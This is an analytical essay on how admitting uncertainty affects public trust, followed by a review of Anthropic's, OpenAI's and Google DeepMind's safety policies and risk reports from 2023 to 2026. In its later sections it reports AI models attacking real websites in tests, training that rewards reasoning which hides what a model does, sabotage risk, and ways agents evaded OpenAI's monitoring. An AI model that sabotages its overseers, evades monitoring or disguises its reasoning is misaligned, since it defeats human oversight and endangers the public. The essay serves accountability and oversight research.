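Psychologists usually report such differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the answers follow a bell curve, the chance that a random reader of one version trusts less than a random reader of the other is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A chance of 50% means no difference. The table pools the first four experiments.

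| Compared with the bare figure | Effect on trust (*d*) | Chance that a reader of this version trusts less |
|---|---|---|
| Range, trust in the number | −0.15 | 54% |
| Range, trust in the source | −0.03 | 51% |
| Vague sentence, trust in the number | −0.55 | 65% |
| Vague sentence, trust in the source | −0.21 | 56% |

The vague sentence may have done worse because it left people to guess how wrong the number might be. The unemployment range extended only 5% either side of the figure, but people who read "somewhat higher or lower" may well have pictured a much wider one, and they rated the numbers as considerably more uncertain.

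Trust hardly changed even when the range was wide. In the third experiment, readers learned that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, so the top of the range was more than 12 times the bottom. However, readers may not have paid much attention to the width. When van der Bles and colleagues halved and doubled the range in the second experiment, people did not find the number significantly more or less uncertain. The public might therefore see little difference between a reactor study with error bounds of a factor of 5 and one with a factor of 30, and experts may have to explain in words that a range is wide. The word "estimated" alone had no effect, even on how certain people thought the figure was.

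In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a real article on unemployment on the BBC News website answered a short survey. Showing a range around the headline figure did not reduce their trust in the number, the statisticians or the journalist. These readers had chosen to take part and already thought well of the statisticians.

Other researchers have replicated the main result. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, by van der Bles, Schneider and their colleagues, reports a survey of 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics. The survey covered 12 countries, according to Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*. Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source, while saying only that the number was uncertain could lower trust in both. A second study, with 2,309 people, found that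 ranges did just as little harm when given around projections, which is relevant because most safety reassurances are about the future.

None of the five experiments in 2020 found that admitting uncertainty significantly raised trust, so the public probably won't reward candor immediately.

### An average of zero

*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies that compared admitting uncertainty with not admitting it. On average, admitting uncertainty made no difference to trust in the source, and 23 of the 28 studies found no effect. The result was the same for the seven studies without major design flaws.

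The type of uncertainty matters somewhat. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) reviewed 43 articles in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*. They found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (*d* = 0.09), while reporting that experts disagreed slightly lowered it (*d* = −0.12). The experiments in *Conflictive Uncertainty* found a larger effect. People reading about a medicine rated the credibility of doctors who gave conflicting information at 51, compared with 62 for doctors whose information was merely ambiguous (*d* of about 0.5). One likely reason is that two doctors who contradict each other can't both be right, whereas two who both say "between 50% and 70%" can be. A committee that publishes its members' disagreements may therefore lose more credibility than one that publishes a single wide range.

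An average effect of zero can also result from opposite effects that cancel out. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (2025), Dries, McDowell and colleagues asked Americans for their views, then showed them evidence that agreed or conflicted with those views. In one experiment, 601 people read that COVID-19 vaccines were or were not linked to a form of facial paralysis. In the other, 1,001 people read that hurricanes had or had not become more frequent since 1900. Half of each group also read that the finding was uncertain, and why.

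When a source admitted uncertainty, people who already agreed with its finding trusted the source less, and people who disagreed trusted it more. In the hurricane experiment, when the source admitted no uncertainty, trust in it rose by 0.46 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in how well the finding fit a reader's beliefs. When the source admitted uncertainty, this effect fell by 0.41 to 0.05, which is almost no effect. In the vaccine experiment, admitting uncertainty cut the same effect by about half, from 0.53 to 0.27.

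Van der Bles and colleagues earlier found no such pattern when they divided readers by their attitudes to immigration. Dries and her colleagues suggest that the texts in that earlier work were not controversial enough to produce one. Safety reassurances usually are controversial, so the newer result seems to apply to them better.

If so, an official who admits uncertainty gains trust among doubters and loses some among supporters. That is often worthwhile, because doubters are the people officials most need to reassure. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, found something similar with longer and more realistic texts. In April 2021 they recruited 2,928 unvaccinated British adults. Some read a persuasive message adapted from the National Health Service website, which simply called the COVID-19 vaccines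 safe and effective. Others read a balanced version that added side effects, uncertainties and corrections of common mistakes. Average trust was about the same for both versions, but people who doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced one more. Only the 14% who were keenest on the vaccines found the persuasive version slightly more trustworthy.

### When candor costs acceptance

The goals of being believed and getting people to act can conflict. In a second experiment, Kerr and colleagues gave people either a persuasive or a balanced text about nuclear power plants. Readers trusted the persuasive text less, but it left them more supportive of nuclear power. An official who cared only about this year's planning vote would therefore have good reason to use the persuasive text.

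*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), by Petersen, Bor and colleagues, compared the effects of openly describing a vaccine's drawbacks with those of vague reassurance. The experiments had more than 13,000 participants, half Danish and half American, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Openness about drawbacks made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and did not make people more willing to be vaccinated.

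Vague reassurance therefore seems a poor choice whatever the official wants. Openness is harder to judge, because people may die if it leads them to refuse a vaccine that would have protected them, as the BSE Inquiry recognized when it discussed vaccines made with cattle material. Officials might accept this risk to keep people's trust for the next emergency, but the experiments measured trust only once and did not show that it lasts that long. However, the balanced message in Kerr and colleagues' vaccine experiment, which also described the benefits, did not reduce willingness to be vaccinated.

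When evidence is weak, a candid speaker should want people to trust the claim somewhat less. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments (6,489 participants) that tested the effect of telling people how good the evidence behind a public health claim was. Labels of "low" or "uncertain" quality reduced trust in the claim and made people less likely to use it in their decisions. Giving a reason for the label did not help. A label of "high" quality had about the same effect as no label.

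People apparently assume that evidence is good unless someone says otherwise, so officials who don't mention that their evidence is weak get more trust than it deserves. If they disclose the weakness, they lose only that undeserved trust, and it makes little sense to count the loss as damage from transparency.

Exaggerating uncertainty does harm too. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) replaced its statement that vaccines do not cause autism with one saying a link could not be ruled out, although the research is fairly clear that there isn't one. In *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines*, Böhm, Schneider and colleagues (2026) showed 2,989 American adults versions of the agency's information. People who read the new wording thought vaccines riskier, were less willing to be vaccinated and trusted the CDC less. The effect was similar whatever their politics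 (CIDRAP, *Words matter*).

This study used a real agency's words, which makes it more realistic than most but harder to interpret. Readers may have reacted to the uncertainty itself, or they may have noticed that the agency was contradicting nearly every other medical authority. Either way, the result is a reason not to add doubt as a precaution, since experts can be wrong by claiming to know too little as well as too much.

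### When later evidence contradicts the speaker

The studies so far measured trust before anything had gone wrong. The historical cases are mostly about what happened afterward, and the benefits of admitting uncertainty are clearer there.

In November 2020, before most people knew how well the COVID-19 vaccines worked, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 people in Britain to imagine a government representative announcing a new vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). One group heard that the vaccine was 60% effective and would allow the government to lift restrictions. The other heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that restrictions might end. Everyone then read that the most reliable research put the figure nearer to 40%.

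People who heard the confident announcement and people who heard the cautious one trusted the representative equally at first. After the new research, those who had heard the confident version trusted the representative less than the others did (*d* = 0.34). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had heard the cautious version would be more trusting about 60% of the time. The gap in willingness to be vaccinated was smaller (*d* = 0.20) and could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.07), although willingness fell significantly further among those who had heard the confident version.

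Admitting uncertainty reduced the fall in trust but did not prevent it. Batteux and colleagues report that, after setting aside variation due to other factors, the arrival of the contradicting research explained 37% of the remaining variation in trust, while the difference that wording made to its impact explained 3%. Being wrong damaged trust in the speaker much more than having sounded too sure. The cautious group heard a range, an explanation and words like "hopefully" together, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

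Some rough arithmetic suggests when a speaker who cares only about trust should admit uncertainty. Let *c* be the trust lost by admitting it if nothing goes wrong, *g* the trust saved if later evidence contradicts the speaker, and *p* the chance of a contradiction. Admitting uncertainty pays on average if *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means that

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *g*)

If *g* is 0.34, as in Batteux's experiment, and *c* is 0.03, the average loss of trust from giving a range in the 2020 experiments, the threshold is about 8%. For a vague warning, which lowered trust by 0.21, it is 38%. These figures are only illustrative because they come from different experiments on different subjects, but they suggest that an expert who sees even a one-in-ten chance of having to retract a number would do well to publish a range with it. A speaker with a duty to be honest should do so even if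 the chance is lower.

Two other experiments support the result. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues tested the reassurance most like those that failed in the historical cases. They had 800 people read an invented statement in which a public health authority said there was no link between a new COVID-19 vaccine and inflammation of the heart muscle. When that finding was later overturned, the authority kept more trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start. The participants were a convenience sample, recruited because they were easy to reach.

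Stedtnitz and colleagues surveyed 2,165 British adults in December 2020. Giving people a confidence interval for a hypothetical vaccine's safety and effectiveness did not make them less willing to take it. When the results later turned out worse than expected but still within the interval, having seen the interval partly protected their confidence in the vaccine. In Batteux's experiment, the new figure fell outside the announced range, so a range may help even if it turns out to be too narrow.

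In *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020), Kreps and Kriner report less encouraging results about admitting uncertainty. They ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans on COVID-19 projections, which scientists were then revising often. Emphasizing the uncertainty of the projections reduced trust in some contexts. Downplaying it raised support for science-based policies, at least at first, but a reversal in the projections could shrink that gain or even reduce trust in science. Criticism of the science from Democratic politicians did more damage than criticism from Republicans.

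### Admitting a mistake

In Batteux's experiment, people found the new research for themselves, and the representative never admitted being wrong. An apology or a correction might have made their reaction better or worse.

Studies suggest that when individual scientists admit faults in their work or accept that they might be wrong, this does little harm to trust and may increase it. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) found that people thought researchers more trustworthy if they criticized their own work and intended to do better. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists and their research* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,034 people, on topics including medicine, psychology and climate science. People trusted a scientist more, and believed the research more, when the scientist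 was described as high rather than low in intellectual humility, meaning a readiness to accept that one might be wrong.

These results are encouraging but hard to apply to a failed safety reassurance. Part of the difference may come from people disliking a scientist who is described as arrogant. And a researcher who retracts a psychology finding has usually not hurt anyone, whereas in 1996 the British government had to tell people that beef it had called safe might kill them. Nobody knows whether humility would increase trust as much in a case like that.

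A better experiment would reflect the choice officials face. An official who discovers a mistake can admit it and certainly lose some trust, or keep quiet and hope that nobody notices. The experiment would compare people who hear the official admit the mistake, people who learn of it from a journalist, and people who never learn of it. The third group would probably trust the official most, which is why officials are tempted to keep quiet. The difference in trust between the first two groups would show how much an official gains by admitting the mistake before a journalist reports it.

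### What short texts leave out

Most of these experiments last only minutes. The online surveys in the 2020 study took about 12 minutes, and participants in Batteux's experiment only imagined the week between the announcement and the new research. Over a real week, many people would forget the range, and some would forget the announcement. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a 2025 review, calls for studies of long-term as well as short-term reactions.

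An even bigger gap is the lack of evidence on repetition. British officials reassured people about beef for years, but the *d* of 0.34 describes one contradiction of one announcement. Repeated contradictions might add up until nobody believed the speaker, or people might get used to revisions and stop minding them. Admitting uncertainty could also become less effective with repetition, since a listener who hears "we are not sure" for the tenth time may start to doubt that the agency is useful.

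Most of the speakers in these experiments also have no track record. Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* reports that 27 of the 28 studies in the 2026 meta-analysis used invented texts. An invented authority has never hidden an accident or changed its account, so people can judge it only by the text. A real authority's record may matter far more than whether it gives a range. None of the experiments described here used an AI company as the speaker, and people may read an admission differently when it comes from a business with a product to sell.

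Everyone in these experiments sees the admission of uncertainty, but outside the laboratory it often doesn't reach the public. Officials cut the BSE committee's doubts, and few people read beyond the summary of the reactor study. The experiments can show that giving a range does little harm to trust, but not whether a minister or a newspaper will repeat it.

Trust in real institutions can also change much more than it does in most of these studies. A 2026 poll by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health found that trust in American state public health agencies had fallen from 80% to 66% in one year. The poll does not show how much of the drop, if any, came from what the agencies said about risk. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. About 35% said that scientists' and politicians'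 communication had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of those felt that important information had been missing. However, these people were explaining their own attitudes after the fact, and someone who already distrusts vaccines may readily blame official communication.

A stronger test would randomly assign people to receive either ranges or bare assurances, then follow them for a year or two as a real agency issued and revised its statements. Researchers could ethically compare different ways of expressing the same uncertainty. But they could hardly ask an agency to tell half the public that a technology was safe when its own scientists did not believe it, so the best evidence on long campaigns of overconfidence will probably keep coming from history.

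## AI developers' safety promises and risk reports, 2023 to 2026

Most of those experiments used invented speakers with no track record, whereas companies that build AI have a short one. Since 2023 they have published promises about what they will do if their models become dangerous and, more recently, estimates of how dangerous the models already are. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed examples of both and has publicly revised both.

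### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) limited its Responsible Scaling Policy to catastrophes, such as terrorists using a model to make a biological weapon or a model causing destruction on its own. Nobody knew when models would be able to do such things, so the company wrote if-then commitments, which are promises to apply stated safeguards, or to stop, once a model reaches a stated capability. The first version of the policy followed a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano and the testing group ARC Evals were developing. ARC Evals later became METR, a nonprofit that now reviews Anthropic's reports.

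The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in some detail and left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more. If a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards were not ready, the company would pause.

This kind of promise is easier to defend than "British beef is perfectly safe", because it doesn't depend on the danger being small. The company also says in advance what it will do if the danger grows, which the British government failed to do for the Cumbrian farmers. But the promise works only if someone can tell when a model has reached the stated capability and the company then keeps its word while rivals are catching up.

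In a post about later changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) said the policy had led it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that read users' questions and the model's answers and block those that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The company switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the 2023 announcement, and nine other companies eventually followed.

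In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) also reported several small lapses from the policy's first year, including a round of tests it finished three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six because it thought rushing was making the tests worse.

### An exception that grew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had always contained an exception, and Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organization, trace how it changed in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic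 would then also have to press the US government to regulate.

The 2023 exception covered a situation close to the end of the world, while the 2024 exception covered the much more likely case of a careless competitor with a capable model. Yet the introduction to the 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. The 2024 exception was in a footnote, as was the 1975 reactor study's explanation of which deaths its figures for large accidents left out.

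Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression its promise to pause was binding, and that it did not correct the many people who took it that way. Most people who hear of a promise never read the footnotes, so a company that learns of such a misunderstanding should correct it.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer contained a general promise to pause.

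One of Anthropic's reasons was that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. It said its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that a model would be much help to someone in a real laboratory. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

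Anthropic had similar trouble judging whether a model could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Two weeks before the rewrite, it decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not, but added that this ability was getting harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked.

Another reason was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company had hoped that governments would require every developer to take the same precautions by the time models became really dangerous, but politicians had become more interested in economic growth and in winning the AI race. Some of the strongest safeguards were also too difficult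 for any company to achieve alone. According to the research organization RAND, nobody can yet secure a model against the most capable government hackers.

Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to notice danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended the company's reasoning in a long post. Williams and Freund report that he acknowledged that the biggest change was moving away from an implied promise to pause. He also stressed how much work the ASL-3 safeguards had taken, and thought sufficient regulation was unlikely.

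The argument about competition depends on comparing a few risks. Let *r* be the risk that a company removes by pausing, and *d* the risk it adds by leaving the field to less careful developers. Pausing makes the world safer only if *r* > *d*. But a pause might also persuade governments and other companies to take the danger seriously. If this removes a further risk *s*, the condition becomes

*r* + *s* > *d*

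Nobody can measure *d* or *s*, and a company that profits from continuing has a reason to believe that *d* is large and *s* is small. Anthropic's argument may still be correct, but the company is badly placed to judge it. Anthropic also conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before a rival had forced it to choose.

### Broken promise or overdue honesty?

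The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the promises Anthropic was breaking. In August 2026, he argued in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that a company should honor a threshold even when it has come to think that crossing it would be harmless, because that is what commitments are for. He would let companies loosen a rule if they had good evidence, since otherwise nobody would dare to write a strict one. But he wants them to meet a much higher standard when a model is about to cross the threshold, because people in a hurry to release something will find reasons to do it.

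The timing of version 3.0 somewhat supports this worry. Under the old policy, if a model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The company said this capability was getting hard to rule out, and two weeks later it removed both the threshold and the obligation. However, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it had done much of what the threshold would have required.

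Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but came to see it more favorably. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly and offered something else. They preferred the open change because pausing would have meant falling behind, and using the exception would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They were less upset than other critics partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

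Dropping a promise is more honest than leaving it in place when nobody intends to fulfill it. But Anthropic could have been equally honest in October 2024, when it widened the exception but kept calling the policy a commitment not to train or deploy. People who felt deceived in 2026 could reasonably complain about the 16 months in between, even if they accepted every argument for the new policy.

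### What remains of the pause

Anthropic has amended its Responsible Scaling Policy four times since February. The latest amendment, *Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8.

| Version | When Anthropic would pause or could lower its safeguards |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause if safeguards are not ready, except in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0, October 2024 | As before, but safeguards may be lowered if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
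| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise. Delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0, with a statement that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit |

Both situations involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress. In one, Anthropic is clearly ahead and no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is under control, and it promises to do at least as well. Neither covers a close race against a competitor with poor safeguards, when people might most want someone to stop. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

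The company has also rewritten its thresholds. Version 3.0 described a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. By version 3.4, Anthropic had explained this with an example. If AI normally becomes nine times more powerful each year, by a measure that combines computing power and better algorithms, then doubling the rate of progress means a factor of

9 × 9 = 81

in a year. The company also decided that the pace must double compared with the past, and not just compared with what it would have been without AI. Suppose that progress without AI's help would have slowed to a factor of three a year, and that AI tools doubled it, to a factor of nine. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the overall pace would be no faster than before. It has a reasonable argument for this, since it wants to detect runaway acceleration. But a model could then be doing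 a great deal of the research without triggering anything.

In May, Anthropic changed its threshold for new kinds of biological weapons from models that could "significantly help" a team of moderate means to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company said in August that its models might give such teams significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The new wording is stricter in one respect, because it includes weapons that could do about as much damage as COVID-19, while the old wording required far more. Still, a threshold offers the public little protection if it changes three months before a model might have crossed it.

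### The first Risk Report

To make up for the lost promise, version 3.0 required Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses the overall danger from the company's models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why the company is continuing anyway. The year before, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had judged that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions.

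Anthropic published its first full report, *Risk Report* (2026), along with version 3.0. The table compares that report's ratings with what happened in the second report, in August, as The Next Web and Mowshowitz described it.

| Danger | February rating | August |
|---|---|---|
| Models sabotaging the organizations that use them | Very low but not negligible | Raised to low |
| Models automating research | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
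| Chemical or biological weapons of known kinds | Very low but not negligible | February's rating corrected to low |
| New kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Still low |

In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. The section was about five pages long, compared with about 45 for sabotage. Anthropic's main argument was that Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate research. METR objected that this overlooked the effects of a model that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it.

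Like the Lewis group in 1978, METR criticized the confidence of an estimate. It did not offer a different estimate or conclude that the risk was high. METR was less critical of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

Anthropic gave METR non-public material for its review of the automated research section, and METR (2026) published an original and an updated version, with an appendix on the differences. The reactor study's critics waited three years for a comparable review, which Congress had to request.

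### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic pays outside vendors for contractors who help train its models by talking to them and rating the answers. From May 2025, when the company first released models with the ASL-3 classifiers, until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any of the contractors' conversations. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged about 133 million messages and replies with the models.

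The Next Web reports that this happened because the conversations carried a software flag meant only for internal use, which turned off both blocking and logging. Nobody reviewing the logs could therefore have spotted the problem. Many of the vendors also had no screening that would have stopped even an unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic admitted that such a person could probably have got a job with one of them before April 2026, and that a job in red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) would have been enough.

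Since 2024, the policy had allowed Anthropic to use looser filters for testing and for trusted users, relying instead on access controls and monitoring. But in this case the monitoring was off and the screening was weak, so the arrangement seems to have fallen short of that standard too.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had a Claude model read everything the contractors had written, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clear misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk.

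This is probably right, since very few people want to build such weapons and most of the conversations were short. But the evidence is weaker than the large numbers make it seem. A malicious contractor hired as a red-teamer would have left transcripts among the 378, where harmful questions would look like part of the job. By the rule of three, finding no misuse in a random 30 is consistent with misuse in up to 10% of the 378, or nearly 40 transcripts. Reading all 378 would have taken a few people a few days. The review also depended on the Claude model flagging the right conversations, so it would help to know how many planted examples it could find.

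### The correction

The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February report. The company had not considered that the risk might arise on the contractors' platforms. In August it therefore raised its assessment of what the risk had been in February from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic had called the weapons risk very low based on safeguards that were not running everywhere. British ministers made a similar mistake about slaughterhouses. More biology tests would not have exposed Anthropic's error, which concerned the company's own software settings.

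Anthropic was right to correct the rating even though it found no misuse. A risk estimate is about what could have happened, so a lack of misuse would not have made "very low" any better justified. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, was pleasantly surprised by how much embarrassing information it volunteered.

But the correction was slow. The gap closed in April, and the public did not read about it until August 14. The policy requires Anthropic to publish extra reports between the scheduled ones when it has a significantly more dangerous model, but not when it learns that an old assessment was wrong. The company can act faster. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on its Mythos Preview model, it added a dated note explaining that testers had attacked only one key part of its monitoring system.

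The correction also got less attention than it deserved. Most news coverage led with the rating for sabotage, which had risen for a different reason. Anthropic said its own arguments probably still supported "very low", but that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Mowshowitz found this hard to follow because the company had separately rated the risk from deliberately corrupted models as "low", and a total can't be lower than one of its parts. He would have called the overall risk "medium".

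For new kinds of biological weapons, the August report gave numbers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the chance that any one capable group would try to develop such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone would then use the weapon, or release it by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the low figures together gives 1 in 200,000 for each group, and multiplying the high ones gives 1 in 500. With ten such groups, the range becomes

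1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50

which matches the overall range that he quotes. The top is 400 times the bottom, whereas the reactor study's range for a meltdown spanned a factor of only 25. These bounds are wide enough to tell readers that nobody knows very much.

The figures may still be too low, because the calculation has the same weakness as the reactor study's. Mowshowitz points out that a government would be much more likely to try if it expected to succeed. A better AI model could therefore raise the first two figures together. If it doubled both, the risk would quadruple.

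### Would anyone notice the next gap?

The most important thing Anthropic said about the missing filters was that, having found this gap, it now thought it more likely that there were others it did not know about. The length of time matters here more than the number of conversations. Suppose that one such gap opens each year, on average, and lasts eleven months before anyone notices. The average number open at any moment is then 11/12, or 0.92, and the chance that at least one is open today is

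1 − e^(−0.92) ≈ 60%

If the company noticed each gap within a week, the chance would be about 2%. The rate of one gap a year is only a guess, but the calculation shows why finding mistakes quickly can improve safety as much as making fewer of them.

Anthropic's other disclosures suggest that it was often slow to discover problems. Mowshowitz lists several from the August report. For several generations of models, Anthropic had wrongly set up the filters meant to keep transcripts of a deceptive model out of the training data. It had also repeatedly let its models' written reasoning affect their rewards in training, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good instead of reasoning that shows what it is doing. More than once, the company believed it had fixed nearly all instances of this problem and then found more. In one set of tests, models had unintended access to the internet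 141,006 times and attacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed this only when similar trouble at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

A second incident on the contractors' platforms shows why quick discovery matters. In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic told the company that a few contractors had got a key that let them use its models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but had relied on a tip to discover it.

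Anthropic also gave one of its own models access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to criticize a draft of the August report. The model's review disclosed its conflict of interest and described the section it covered as candid and largely faithful, but called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticized the company for completely redacting one particularly informative incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but did not revise the report to address them. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing them, but readers can do little with the knowledge that an incident is important if they don't know what it was.

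No outsider was required to check. The policy requires Anthropic to get an external review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. Since April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in how the company is run, has been able to ask for a review at any time, but it did not ask for one in August.

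### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's competitors had made their promises conditional too. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened. It would also have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that some safeguards do much less good unless everyone adopts them, and that its adoption of them might depend on what others did.

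The OpenAI and Google DeepMind clauses rest on the same reasoning as Anthropic's, and outsiders should be equally wary of all three. OpenAI's had clearer conditions than Google DeepMind's, but each company would decide for itself whether a competitor had been careless enough to free it from its own promise. If each company thinks the others are careless, all three could lower their safeguards without breaking their own rules.

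The companies' mistakes are also hard to compare. The Next Web observes that no rival has published anything similar about failures in its own safeguards. The others may have had fewer failures, but it is equally possible that they have not looked for them or have not told anyone. Government reviewers had the same difficulty in 1955 with vaccine makers that did not report their discarded lots.

When outsiders examined OpenAI closely, they found a similar gap. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes a three-week test of how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally. The testers found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also learned that, when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since said it monitors all such runs for its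 most capable models.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and in some cases assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

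No court has yet decided whether these accusations are true. They concern ordinary products and individual victims, not the catastrophes that the companies' frameworks cover. But they could matter for both, because a court can order a company to hand over its internal records. If OpenAI's staff had doubts that its public statements left out, lawyers may find them, much as the BSE Inquiry found the softened drafts about beef.

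### Assessors inside the companies

In the fall of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI let outside assessors work inside the company for longer periods. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

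OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI has invited more organizations than Anthropic, which makes it less likely that they will all miss the same problem. The right to ask for delays is a weakness, because a warning may be of little use once a model is on sale.

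Either arrangement might have caught the missing filters sooner, since someone with an employee's access can ask which systems the classifiers cover. Anthropic compared its assessors to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't ask them to leave. Anthropic invited METR's staff, and an assessor who hopes to be invited back may hesitate to reach a harsh conclusion. METR showed some independence by publishing its unfavorable review of the February report, and the best evidence will be what happens after it publishes something much more damaging.

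### What employees told Axios

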